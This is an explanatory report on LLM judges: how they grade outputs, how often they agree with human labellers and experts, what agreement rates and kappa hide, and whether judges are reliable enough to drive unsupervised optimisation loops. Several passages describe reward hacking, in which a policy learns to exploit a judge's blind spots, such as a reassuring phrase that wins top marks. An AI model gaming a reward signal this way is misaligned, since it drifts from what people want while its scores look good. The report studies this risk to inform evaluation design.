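# How well LLM judges agree with people, and whether that is enough to drive unsupervised optimisation

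## What is an LLM judge, and what is an unsupervised optimisation loop?

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on a large amount of text to continue whatever text it receives, which lets it answer questions, write code or summarise a contract. An LLM judge is an LLM that grades or compares such outputs in place of a person. Developers usually make one by writing grading instructions for an off-the-shelf model, though some train a model for the job. The judge applies written criteria and returns a yes or no, a score, or a choice between two candidates, in a form that other software can use.

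LLM judges were first used as a cheap way to measure models. Many are now also used for optimisation, where their verdicts determine what a model learns to write more of or which version of a prompt is deployed, often with nobody checking. The usual evidence for trusting a judge is its agreement rate, which is how often its verdicts match human ones, say 70 to 80 percent of the time. It is harder to tell whether a rate like that is good enough for optimisation than whether it is good enough for measurement.

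### One judge call

*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) prints a typical judge prompt with a worked example. A user asks whether to go to hospital if unconscious, and the candidate answer advises staying at home until the user gets better. The judge also receives one item from a rubric, the list of written criteria for this question. The item is that the answer should tell the user to go to the hospital if unconscious. The judge returns a short explanation that the assistant did not do this, and a field named "criteria_met" with the value false.

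Much of the prompt deals with awkward cases. If an item contains several requirements, the answer must meet all of them. If an item lists examples after "such as", the answer doesn't have to mention every one. If an item describes a fault, such as being too wordy, the judge should return true only when the answer has that fault.

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of detail in grading. Holistic grading gives one overall judgement, analytic rubrics give separate scores for dimensions such as accuracy and clarity, and atomic rubrics break quality into yes-or-no propositions like the hospital item. Software then has to combine the item verdicts into one score. In Zhang and colleagues' scheme, each item has a weight, and the score is the total weight of the items met divided by the total of the positive weights. Suppose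 a rubric has three desirable items worth 5, 3 and 2 points and one fault worth −4. An answer that meets the 5-point and 2-point items but commits the fault scores (5 + 2 − 4) / 10, or 0.3.

### Pointwise, pairwise, and with a reference answer

The hospital call is an example of pointwise judging, in which the judge grades a single answer on its own. In pairwise judging, the judge sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one or, in some setups, declares a tie. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes the trade-off. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of competitors, so ten systems make 45 pairs and a hundred make 4,950. Pointwise grading avoids this growth, but it can miss small differences between two answers, and absolute scores tend to shift more than comparisons do when the judge model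 changes. In pairwise judging, some judges favour whichever answer comes first, so Zheng and colleagues ran each comparison in both orders and counted a win only if the same answer won both times.

Pointwise scores are easy to convert into preferences. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) compares the two candidates' scores. But coarse verdicts produce many ties. When Zhang and colleagues trained models on yes-or-no verdicts, 26 to 38 percent of pairs of answers to the same question received identical scores. Using a rating from 0 to 10 instead lowered the share of ties in every setting they tried.

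A judge may also receive a reference answer to compare with the candidate's. Zheng and colleagues use a sum about a bookshop to show why this helps. A customer buys five books at $20, three at $30 and two at $45, which comes to $280. One candidate answered $115 and the other $295. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, judged $295 correct and made an arithmetic error in its own working that gave the same total. When the researchers asked GPT-4 the question separately, it answered $280. Across ten mathematics questions, each judged with the candidates in both orders, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 judgements. Telling it to solve the problem first cut that to 6. Showing it a reference answer cut it to 3, even though GPT-4 had written that reference itself, before seeing the candidates. A current model would be unlikely to get this sum wrong, but a judge can presumably still repeat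 a candidate's mistake on problems it finds harder.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook-style survey, recommends giving the judge a reference answer, particularly for factual tasks where the judge's own knowledge may be unreliable. Suitable reference answers are often unavailable. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* reports no reference-based results for WP-Bench, one of its datasets, because that dataset lacks appropriate reference answers.

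### Why people use judges

Ordinary code can grade some outputs, for example by running a program's tests or comparing a number with the right one. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for developers, describes such checks as fast, cheap and reproducible, but brittle when a valid answer takes an unexpected form. In its example of a customer-support agent, code confirms that the database records a refund, while an LLM judge decides whether the agent showed empathy for the customer's frustration. People could also judge empathy, and the guide treats expert human grading as the gold standard, but it is slow and expensive.

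The cost of human grading depends on the work. *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026) puts human grading of one short rationale at about $0.60, for three annotators spending a minute each, against $0.017 and two seconds for an LLM judge. For labelling TikTok comments as hate speech, *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) reports 8.3 cents per human label and 0.1 cents per machine label. Specialists cost far more. *Metric Match* (2026) cites rates of up to $500 an hour for oncologists. In some fields, an ordinary project can't buy enough expert time at any price it could pay. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) describes document search in financial services, where only subject-matter experts can tell a good query from a poor one, and they have too little time to give feedback at the scale needed for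 training.

A more hopeful argument for judges is that recognising a good answer is often easier than writing one. If so, a model can usefully grade work that it could not reliably produce. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, base a training method on this difference in difficulty, but they warn that rubric-based judges are often imprecise and that a model in training can learn to exploit them.

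Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, trace LLM judging to the 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues, which found that GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other. The method spread quickly to other benchmarks and then to hundreds of commercial deployments. Chen and colleagues count Constitutional AI, Anthropic's 2022 method for training a model using written principles, among the early work that made criteria explicit. They describe rubrics as being used mainly for measurement up to 2023 and then increasingly for training.

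### Four uses of a verdict

The simplest way to use a judge's verdicts is to discard whatever fails. In *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?*, the judge accepted 247 rationales, and a majority of human graders accepted 238 of those. It also rejected 33 that the graders would have kept. Such a judge may suit someone who wants a clean collection and can spare a few good items.

People can also use verdicts to compare two systems. MT-Bench, the question set that Zheng and colleagues built, has 80 questions, each with a follow-up, so a system's pointwise result is an average of 160 scores. A single verdict has little effect on that average. A person reads the averages and decides what to do.

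Selection among candidates is different because the judge's choice goes straight to the user. In best-of-n selection, a model writes n answers and the system returns the one that the judge scores highest. When Zhang and colleagues tried this, the average gain over a single answer rose from 7.8 points with 4 candidates per question to 17.2 with 40. A second, stronger language model measured those gains against the rubric items, so they show agreement between two judges, which is weaker evidence than human approval would be.

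Finally, verdicts can guide repeated changes to whatever produces the outputs, whether that is a prompt, a program, or a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Mistakes here can affect more answers than a bad selection, which spoils only one. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that a misleading instruction in a shared prompt can affect an entire class of future answers.

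### The optimisation loop

Steering of this kind takes the form of an optimisation loop, which has four steps:

1. Produce candidates, such as several answers to a question or several versions of a prompt.
2. Score them with the judge.
3. Keep the high scorers, or adjust the model so that outputs like them become more likely.
4. Begin again from the changed prompt, program or model.

A single round of best-of-n selection stops after the third step and leaves the underlying model unchanged. An optimisation loop returns to the first step, which allows small advantages to accumulate.

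When the loop changes a model's weights, that model is called the policy. Zhang and colleagues used a common algorithm called GRPO. For each question, the policy wrote eight answers and the judge scored them all. GRPO then made the answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. If all eight tied, the policy learned nothing from them.

Prompt loops edit a model's prompt and leave its weights unchanged. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes one that ran in production on contract review and similar work. One model diagnoses the failures of the current prompt, another drafts an edit, and a third grades the edit. If the edit passes this grading and some mechanical checks, software applies it and re-runs the test cases. The software keeps the new prompt only if the pass rate is at least as high as before. For free-form outputs, an LLM judge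 decides whether each case has passed.

In this report, such a loop is unsupervised if no person inspects the outputs or corrects the score between rounds, even if people wrote the rubric and labelled examples beforehand. This differs from the older use of the word in machine learning, where it refers to learning from unlabelled data.

There is good reason to leave the loop unsupervised, because human grading is slow and expensive. The medical training set that Zhang and colleagues used contains 17,011 questions, so a single pass with eight answers per question produces about 136,000 answers. At the 60 cents and three minutes of human labour per item quoted above, grading them all would cost about $82,000 and take some 6,800 hours. The next pass would need new labels, because the policy would by then be writing different answers. By contrast, *Autorubric* (2026) reports a smaller training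 run, with 402 prompts in all, in which the judge cost about $12 for 50 training steps.

### Target and proxy

The target of a loop is what people want from the outputs, such as correct advice, sound code, or a summary that leaves out nothing important. The proxy is the number the loop raises, which here is the judge's score. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) deliberately separates the two, using questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. On questions that come with a hint, the proxy gives credit for the hinted answer. On the rest it gives credit for the correct answer, as the true reward does on every question. When a hint is wrong, a system can raise its proxy score only by answering the question incorrectly.

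Outside such experiments nobody can compute the target directly, so researchers use human labels instead. Labellers make mistakes, and a judge that always agreed with them would repeat those mistakes. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) argues that researchers have never settled what human judgement of text consists of or how to collect it, and that matching it therefore does not prove a judge valid.

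The gap between proxy and target can be harmless. Wahi gives the example of a judge that adds the same constant to every score. Its scores are all wrong, but it still ranks every set of candidates perfectly, so a loop that relies on the ranking is unaffected. But suppose a judge is right about 99 of every 100 answers a policy currently writes, and gives the other one top marks because it contains a reassuring phrase. Used as a filter, this judge lets through one bad answer in a hundred. In a training loop, the phrase gets a high score whenever it appears, so the policy uses it more often. Before long, the policy no longer writes the kind of answers on which the judge was 99 percent accurate.

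Researchers disagree about how often real loops go this way. Wahi, who spent months running them, argues that a loop "does not average evaluator error away, it ascends it". *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) argues nearly the opposite, that this kind of training is robust to erroneous rewards. Zhang and colleagues found that more accurate judgements do not necessarily produce better policies. These positions are easier to reconcile if the number of errors matters less than where they fall and how the system uses the judgements. A judge that is wrong about one answer in five could then be harmless in one use and do serious damage in another, with the same agreement rate in both.

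## How often do LLM judges agree with people?

The 80 percent figure comes from a 2023 experiment and excludes every comparison that either the person or the judge called a tie. Including ties lowers it to 66 percent. Later studies report agreement rates from 55 to 96 percent. The rate depends partly on which model is the judge, but often more on the task, who the labellers are and how the researchers handled ties.

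### Where the 80 percent comes from

Zheng and colleagues collected answers to the 80 MT-Bench questions from six models, from GPT-4 down to LLaMA-13B, a small Meta model not trained to follow instructions. They asked 58 people, mostly graduate students, to judge answers to at least 20 questions each. Each person saw a question with answers from two unnamed models and picked the better one or declared a tie, then did the same for the follow-up question. This produced about 3,000 votes. GPT-4 judged the same pairs.

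The paper defines agreement as the probability that GPT-4 and a randomly chosen labeller give the same verdict on a randomly chosen question. With ties counted as a third possible verdict, the rate was 66 percent, where random guessing would give 33. Verdicts that flipped with the order of the answers counted as ties. Among comparisons where both GPT-4 and the labeller picked a winner, the rate was 85 percent, where guessing would give 50. Two labellers agreed with each other 63 percent of the time with ties and 81 percent without them. On the follow-up questions, labellers agreed slightly more often, at 67 and 82 percent, while GPT-4's rates stayed the same. The paper's summary uses the figures without ties when it reports agreement of over 80 percent, the same level as between humans.

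Dropping the ties removes more than a third of the votes, since the 66 percent figure is based on 1,343 votes and the 85 percent figure on 859. In the dropped cases, GPT-4, the labeller or both found no winner, and the published counts imply that the two agreed only about a third of the time. This matters to a developer checking whether a small change improved a system, because many of the old and new answers will be about equally good.

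Leaving out ties also makes different judges look more alike. The same paper used votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better reply. On about 3,000 of these votes, GPT-4 agreed with the visitors 64 percent of the time and GPT-3.5, its weaker predecessor, 54 percent. Without ties, the rates were 87 and 83 percent. GPT-3.5 had fewer clear verdicts to compare, and these were presumably on the easier pairs.

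Agreement also depends on how much the models being compared differ in quality. Zheng and colleagues calculated agreement separately for each pair of models, again excluding ties, and found that it rose from about 70 percent for models of similar quality to nearly 100 percent for the most unequal. Answers from GPT-4 and LLaMA-13B, for example, are easy to tell apart. For two versions of the same product, agreement will probably be nearer to 70 percent than to the average.

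### Three years of better models

Much stronger models have since replaced all six of those systems, but researchers still test judges on the human votes. Norman and colleagues ran 21 judges from nine providers in March and April 2026 and collected about 541,000 judgments. They used three sets of paired answers:

- MT-Bench, with 2,391 comparisons that people had voted on.
- JudgeBench, with 350 items labelled for objective correctness, in subjects such as mathematics and coding.
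- RewardBench, with 2,981 pairs, each made up of a chosen answer and a rejected one.

On MT-Bench, the judges agreed with the human votes 79 to 85 percent of the time, excluding comparisons that the labeller called a tie. The best judge of 2026 scored about the same as GPT-4 did in 2023. However, Zheng and colleagues, who reported the GPT-4 result, also excluded comparisons that the judge called a tie. This makes the test easier, so judges may have improved slightly since then. Scores ranged from 83 to 96 percent on RewardBench and from 65 to 96 percent on JudgeBench.

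Three generations of OpenAI models show the difference between the benchmarks clearly.

| Judge | Released | MT-Bench | RewardBench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 83.2% | 88.3% | 66.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2025 | 83.0% | 90.6% | 75.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2026 | 83.6% | 94.0% | 81.2% |

Llama 3.3 70B, a Meta model from 2024, did slightly better than GPT-5.4 on MT-Bench, with 84.1 percent agreement. On JudgeBench it scored 66.4 percent, almost 15 points below GPT-5.4. A team that chose its judge by MT-Bench agreement could easily pick the model that is much worse at spotting wrong answers.

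*JudgeBench* (2024) reported that a GPT-4o judge scored 56.6 percent on its benchmark, even with a prompt that told it to work out its own answer before looking at the candidates. Norman and colleagues got a score ten points higher from GPT-4o, presumably because they used a different prompt and scoring method. Such differences make it risky to compare rates across papers, but they can't account for the rise to 96 percent that Norman and colleagues found with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The team switched off step-by-step reasoning in every model with a built-in reasoning mode, including Gemini, so some scores might be higher with it on.

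Progress has probably been uneven because a question of correctness has an answer, which a model that is better at mathematics or coding is more likely to find. The label for such a question doesn't depend on who assigns it. An MT-Bench label is one person's vote, so when people disagree, even a more capable judge can't match all their votes.

Judges that agree with people 85 percent of the time may have almost nothing left to gain on this test, because people often disagree with each other. Zheng and colleagues found that two people agree 81 percent of the time. If the same share of people, p, prefer the more popular answer on every question, two people picked at random agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², and 81 percent agreement implies that p is about 0.89. A judge that always chose the more popular answer would then match a random labeller 89 percent of the time. If people are instead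 unanimous on 62 percent of questions and evenly split on the other 38 percent, they still agree with each other 81 percent of the time, but the same judge would match a random labeller only 81 percent of the time. Real questions must fall somewhere between these two cases.

### Agreement with experts

Zheng and colleagues call their labellers experts because they were graduate students, whom they considered more skilled than the average crowd worker. LLM judges tend to agree less with professionals who are judging answers in their own field.

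*Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4's judgments with those of ten registered dietitians and ten clinical psychologists. Each expert chose between an answer from GPT-4o and one from GPT-3.5 for 25 questions in their field. GPT-4 judged the same pairs, and neither it nor the experts could call a tie. GPT-4 agreed with the dietitians 64 percent of the time and with the psychologists 60 percent, where guessing would give 50. The dietitians agreed with each other 75 percent of the time and the psychologists 72 percent. Telling GPT-4 to act as an expert in the field raised its agreement to 68 and 64 percent, a gain equivalent to one question in 25. The paper's abstract reports these higher figures.

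The researchers then gave the same questions to people without professional training, ten for each field. With the judge and the answers unchanged, these laypeople agreed with GPT-4 80 percent of the time in both fields, matching the familiar figure. Asking GPT-4 to act as an expert lowered its agreement with them to 76 percent. Szymanski and colleagues suggest that models learn mostly from lay raters' preferences during training, which would explain the result, but they did not test this.

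The experts and GPT-4 also gave different written reasons. The experts marked answers down for outdated or harmful advice that GPT-4 missed. One psychologist objected strongly to an answer that told the user what condition they probably had, based on a couple of vague symptoms. GPT-4 often treated more detailed answers as clearer, while the experts wanted answers short enough for a worried client to take in.

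GPT-4 is an old judge, and these samples are small. HealthBench, a medical benchmark that OpenAI released in 2025, provides far more labels. Physicians read a conversation and a model's reply, then decide whether the reply meets a written criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports 60,896 decisions by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases, usually with two physicians per case. The physicians disagreed on 22.5 percent of the cases. In HealthBench's own analysis, agreement between physicians was 55 to 75 percent, and agreement between physicians and its GPT-4.1 judge was in the same range.

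HealthBench rates its judge by macro F1 instead of an agreement rate. The F1 score for "met" combines how often the judge's "met" verdicts are right with the share of met criteria it finds. Macro F1 averages this with the F1 score for "not met", so the rarer verdict counts equally. The physicians chose "met" 77 percent of the time, so a judge that always returned "met" would agree with them on about 77 percent of decisions, but its macro F1 would be under 0.45. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709.

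Newer judges don't seem to do any better on these labels. *Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, 2026) compared the majority verdict of five models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, with the physicians' majority verdict and found a macro F1 of 0.681. It fell to 0.619 when the five judges used HealthBench's official grading prompt. The sample was smaller than the one used for GPT-4.1, and all five judges ran with little or no reasoning, so these scores don't show that judging has got worse. But they also don't show a rise like the one on JudgeBench.

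A judge's agreement with people looks higher when researchers keep only the clear cases. In *MeditronFO*, Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues (2026) tested judges on answers to tricky patient cases that clinicians had written. They used only the 576 pairs of answers on which all the reviewing clinicians gave the same verdict. For Gemma-4-31B, a fairly small open model from Google, Cohen's kappa was 0.58, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.72 on the 495 pairs left after removing ties. Both figures would presumably be lower if the test included pairs on which the clinicians disagreed.

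### Grading against a reference answer

People and judges agree most when both can see the right answer. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, NVIDIA, 2025) tested 54 models as judges on 1,994 answers to questions about documents. The model and three trained annotators each compared an answer with a reference and decided whether it was right, partly right or wrong. The annotators had to reach 80 percent accuracy in a pilot phase before their work counted. Their average kappa with each other was 0.80.

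The researchers first dropped any model whose scores correlated with the average human score at less than 0.80, which left 36. A judge that marks every answer a little too harshly can still correlate very well, so they also tested whether each remaining judge agreed with the three human annotators about as much as the annotators agreed with one another. They took the judge's average kappa with the annotators, subtracted the annotators' average kappa with one another, and divided the difference by the standard deviation of the human figures. They called a judge human-like if the result was between −1 and 1, as it was for 23 models. Another four scored above 1, meaning they agreed with the annotators more than the annotators agreed with one another, and the researchers called these super-consistent.

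The two groups are not clearly separated. Mixtral 8x22B, the best of the four, had a kappa of 0.813, barely above the human 0.801. Another of the four had 0.804, which is lower than the 0.806 of GPT-4.5, a model classed as only human-like. These small differences may not mean much, because the standard deviation is based on only three human pairs.

Mixtral's first place is more striking. In the tests by Norman and colleagues, the same model was second from last on both MT-Bench and JudgeBench. GPT-5-chat, a much more capable model, had a kappa of only 0.720 in the NVIDIA study and did not qualify as human-like. Checking an answer against a reference is mostly careful reading, and a judge can be good at that without being able to solve the problem. A high score on one kind of judging is therefore weak evidence that a model will do well on another.

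### Matching people who disagree

GPT-4's 85 percent on MT-Bench was higher than the 81 percent between two labellers, but Zheng and colleagues explain why this doesn't show that GPT-4 was a better judge than a person. Suppose three people vote A, A and B. Only one of the three pairs agrees, so human–human agreement is one in three. A judge that votes A agrees with two of the three people. Any judge that usually sides with the majority will therefore get a higher figure than the people do, even if it is no more perceptive than they are.

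A fairer comparison is with the majority verdict, since no judge can agree with a set of votes more often than the majority verdict does. On MT-Bench it matched individual labellers 90 to 91 percent of the time without ties, and 81 to 83 percent with them. The first range is slightly above the 89 percent calculated earlier, probably because each person's own vote counted towards the majority. GPT-4 was therefore about 5 points below the limit without ties and at least 15 points below it with them. The claim that GPT-4 had reached the human level was true in the sense that it could stand in for one more random labeller, but it was still some way from being able to stand in for the group.

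A judge can still be better than a single annotator when there is a standard beyond that annotator's opinion, such as a fact or the view a larger group would reach, because people misread answers and get tired. When labellers in the MT-Bench study disagreed with GPT-4, the researchers showed them its explanation. The labellers called it reasonable in 75 percent of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34 percent. Some had presumably made a mistake, but others may have been swayed by a fluent argument, and the study can't separate the two. There is also some evidence from medicine. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study by Bedi and colleagues in which a panel of LLM judges reached an intraclass correlation of 0.47 with clinicians, against 0.43 between clinicians, where 1 is perfect agreement. The lead is small, and could be explained by the panel siding with the majority.

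Comparing a judge with one annotator's labels can't show that the judge is more accurate than the annotator. Suppose the annotator gets 90 percent of yes-or-no questions right, the judge gets 95 percent right, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will agree on 86 percent of the questions (0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.05). If researchers treat the annotator's labels as the truth, they will conclude that the judge is wrong 14 percent of the time, when its real error rate is 5 percent. Comparing the judge with the majority label of several annotators, or with known correct answers, would give a fairer estimate.

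A judge that agrees with people unusually often may have found the right answer more reliably than any one person or, as Han and colleagues suggest, it may have ignored the subtleties that people were disagreeing about. Their benchmark can't show which explanation is right. The first seems plausible when the judge is checking answers against a reference. On matters of taste or ethics, where a minority view can be reasonable, a developer might worry more about the second than about a low agreement score.

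An LLM judge can also agree with people as well as they agree with each other and still be unreliable, if those people often disagree. When Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues asked which of two answers was safer, Gemma-4-31B's kappa with the clinicians was 0.311, while the clinicians' kappa with each other was 0.306. With agreement this low, one clinician's view of safety tells you little about another's, so neither the judge nor a single clinician is a dependable measure of safety.

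Some of this human disagreement might be avoidable. Borgohain and Mariathas looked for its causes in HealthBench and found that differences between physicians, such as some being stricter than others, accounted for only 2.4 percent of the variation in labels. The odds of a split were about two and a half times as high when the case lacked context or had ambiguous wording, but genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Better-written test cases could therefore raise the limit on agreement, but only a little, because missing context and ambiguity explain only about 3 percent of the variation in disagreement. Most of the rest depends on the particular case in ways that nobody has managed to predict.

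Making LLM judges agree more with each other does not necessarily make them agree more with people. Han and Kim had a model rewrite the parts of a rubric on which their five judges disagreed most, without using any human labels. The judges then agreed with each other noticeably more on a set of news summaries, but their agreement with human experts did not detectably change. The rewrite had made the rubric's meaning clearer, but that meaning was not necessarily the one the experts had in mind.

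### The rates compared

Figures marked κ are kappa values, which cannot be compared directly with the percentages.

| Study | Task and judge | Labellers | Ties | Human–human | Judge–human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | MT-Bench, first questions, GPT-4 | Mostly graduate students | Counted | 63% | 66% |
| Zheng and colleagues | The same | The same | Excluded | 81% | 85% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Chatbot Arena, GPT-4 | Website visitors | Counted | Not measured | 64% |
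| Zheng and colleagues | The same | The same | Excluded | Not measured | 87% |
| Norman and colleagues | MT-Bench, 21 judges | Votes from the 2023 study | Excluded if the human called a tie | Not measured again | 79–85% |
| Norman and colleagues | JudgeBench, 21 judges | None; labels show objective correctness | Excluded | Does not apply | 65–96% |
| Szymanski and colleagues | Dietetics advice, GPT-4 | Dietitians | Not allowed | 75% | 64% (68% when told to act as an expert) |
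| Szymanski and colleagues | Mental health advice, GPT-4 | Clinical psychologists | Not allowed | 72% | 60% (64% when told to act as an expert) |
| Szymanski and colleagues | Both sets of advice, GPT-4 | Laypeople | Not allowed | Not reported | 80% |
| Borgohain and Mariathas, citing HealthBench | Medical criteria, GPT-4.1 | Physicians | None; yes or no | 55–75% | 55–75% |
| Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues | Patient cases, Gemma-4-31B | Clinicians, unanimous pairs only | Counted | Unanimous by selection | κ 0.58 |
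| Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues | The same | The same | Excluded | Unanimous by selection | κ 0.72 |
| Han and colleagues | Answers checked against a reference, best 27 of 54 judges | Trained annotators | None; three-level score | κ 0.80 | κ 0.75–0.81 |

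## What does 80 percent agreement leave out?

Two judges can both agree with people 85 percent of the time even though one catches most of the bad outputs and the other catches none. An agreement rate doesn't separate wrongly accepted outputs from wrongly rejected ones, and it includes agreement that would have happened by chance. It also doesn't show whether the judge's mistakes follow a pattern, which matters most when a model is optimised to raise the judge's score.

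### Correcting for chance

Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, allows for the agreement that a judge can get just by favouring the commoner label:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement rate, and p_e is the agreement rate expected by chance if the judge and the person each assigned labels at random, using each label as often as they actually do.

Suppose people call 1,700 of 2,000 outputs valid, or 85 percent. A judge accepts 96 percent of the valid outputs and 75 percent of the invalid ones. It agrees with people on 1,632 valid outputs and 75 invalid ones, or 85.4 percent of the total. It accepts 1,857 outputs overall, or 92.9 percent. By chance, the judge and people would both choose "valid" 78.9 percent of the time (0.85 × 0.929) and both choose "invalid" 1.1 percent of the time (0.15 × 0.071), so chance agreement, p_e, is 0.80. Kappa is (0.854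 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80), or about 0.27.

The table compares this judge with two others on the same outputs. The true-positive rate is the share of valid outputs a judge accepts, and the false-positive rate is the share of invalid outputs it accepts.

| Judge | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 100% | 100% | 85% | 0 |
| The judge in the example | 96% | 75% | 85% | 0.27 |
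| Equally accurate on both kinds | 85% | 15% | 85% | 0.54 |

The judge in the example gets only seven more outputs right than a judge that accepts every output. Its agreement rate also depends heavily on how many outputs are valid. If only half were valid, the same judge would agree with people 60.5 percent of the time.

Raw agreement can also make a judge look worse than it is. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), a judge using a five-level scale matched the experts' combined score exactly on only 66.7 percent of items, but was within one level on 98.5 percent. Weighted kappa, which penalises large misses more than small ones, was 0.84, within the range of 0.74 to 0.90 between pairs of experts.

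### Judges that accept too much

*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), from the National University of Singapore, tested judges similar to the one in the worked example. Fourteen models wrote feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students. The same models then classified each piece of feedback as valid or invalid. Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models and found about 7.5 percent of it invalid, because it made a wrong suggestion or referred to code that wasn't there.

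Most of the judges accepted more than 96 percent of the valid feedback, but they typically caught less than 25 percent of the invalid feedback. Jain and colleagues call this agreeableness bias. Because only 7.5 percent of the feedback was invalid, the bias barely affects the agreement rate. A judge that accepted 96 percent of the valid feedback and 75 percent of the invalid feedback would agree with the experts about 91 percent of the time, while one that accepted everything would agree 92.5 percent of the time.

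Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid feedback, 53.5 percent, but it accepted only 83.8 percent of the valid feedback. On the same mix its agreement rate would be about 82 percent, so a team choosing by agreement would reject the judge that was best at catching invalid feedback. Kappa wouldn't separate the two judges clearly either, since it is 0.22 for Gemini and 0.24 for the judge that accepted more feedback. The team would have to look at the two error rates separately and decide which mistake is worse.

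These judges date from 2024 and 2025, and the study covers one task. Newer judges don't all err in the same direction. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested three recent LLM judges on seven sets of outputs with graded scores, such as learners' essays and chatbot replies. On six of the seven sets, all three judges scored them lower on average than people did. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) found that leniency on one group of borderline items ranged from 0 percent for GPT-5.5 to 100 percent for Gemini 3.7 Flash. A developer therefore has to measure the direction of error for each judge and task.

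### How 85 percent became a kappa of 0.48

Norman and colleagues recommend kappa, rather than agreement, as the main measure of a judge. On MT-Bench, their 21 judges had agreement rates of 79 to 85 percent but kappas of only 0.38 to 0.51. They conclude that a judge with 85 percent agreement has a kappa of about 0.48.

Correcting for chance can't explain a drop that large. If the first and second answers win equally often, chance agreement is 50 percent, and 85 percent agreement gives a kappa of (0.85 − 0.50) / 0.50, or 0.70. The paper cites MT-Bench's three labels (first answer, second answer and tie), which it describes as balanced. But with three balanced labels, chance agreement is about 33 percent, so the same 85 percent agreement gives a kappa of 0.78.

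The likely explanation is that the paper's kappa includes the ties that its agreement rate leaves out. GPT-4's result in the study by Zheng and colleagues fits this explanation, since its agreement rate of 66 percent with ties counted gives a kappa of about 0.49 if chance agreement is 33 percent. RewardBench provides another check because its labels include no ties. With two balanced labels, kappa should be about one less than twice the agreement rate. For GPT-5.4's agreement rate of 94.0 percent, that gives 0.88, and Norman and colleagues report 0.879.

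About half of the fall from 85 percent to 0.49 comes from putting the ties back, and about half from correcting for chance. The lower figure is still useful because it measures agreement when the judge has to identify ties as well as pick winners. But it doesn't mean the judge is poor at picking the winner when there is one.

### Easy and hard items

The mix of easy and hard items can change the agreement rate as much as the choice of judge does. Suppose a judge agrees with people on 95 percent of easy items and 60 percent of hard ones. If half the items are easy, its overall agreement rate is 77.5 percent. If 80 percent are easy, the rate is 88 percent, so a developer could raise it by about ten points by adding easy items, without changing the judge.

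An easy test also hides differences between judges. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, the judges were right on 96.5 percent of items on average, and all of them gave the same verdict on most items. Two models differed in accuracy by an average of 1.2 points overall, but by 12.7 points on the ambiguous ones.

Hard items can be very common. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) re-examined three sets of human ratings from software engineering. In one set, six volunteers rated 400 commit messages, the short notes that programmers attach to code changes, from 0 to 4. When they rated how well a message described the change, all six gave the same score to only 8.5 percent of messages. The highest and lowest scores were at least two points apart on nearly half.

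On such contested items, LLM judges can appear to do better than people. A study by He and colleagues found two flaws in the usual comparison. It measures the judge against the panel's combined label but measures people against one another, which is a noisier target. It also identifies contested items by disagreement among the same people, so those people are bound to look unreliable on them. For a fairer comparison, the researchers held out each person in turn and compared that person's scores with the median of the others. The best judge from each original study then scored below the human baseline overall. On contested code summaries, a held-out person showed the same apparent advantage as the judge.

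*Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) concludes from earlier studies that well-prompted judges match or exceed the limit set by human agreement on subjective tasks. The results from He and colleagues weaken that conclusion but don't refute it in general, because they cover only software engineering. The studies behind such claims still need the same check. In He and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 were not consistently better than the older judges.

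Disagreement among people won't identify every item that is hard for an LLM judge. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) compared the summaries that were hard for people to rate with those that were hard for LLM judges, after allowing for quality and each rater's strictness. The two groups overlapped only partly. Consistency was harder for the judges, and coherence was harder for the people.

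### Repeatability and validity

A judge that gives the same verdict every time is repeatable, but it is valid only if its verdicts measure what they are supposed to. Norman and colleagues measured test-retest reliability, a judge's agreement with itself when it sees the same items again. They also showed each pair of answers in both orders to measure position bias, the tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears.

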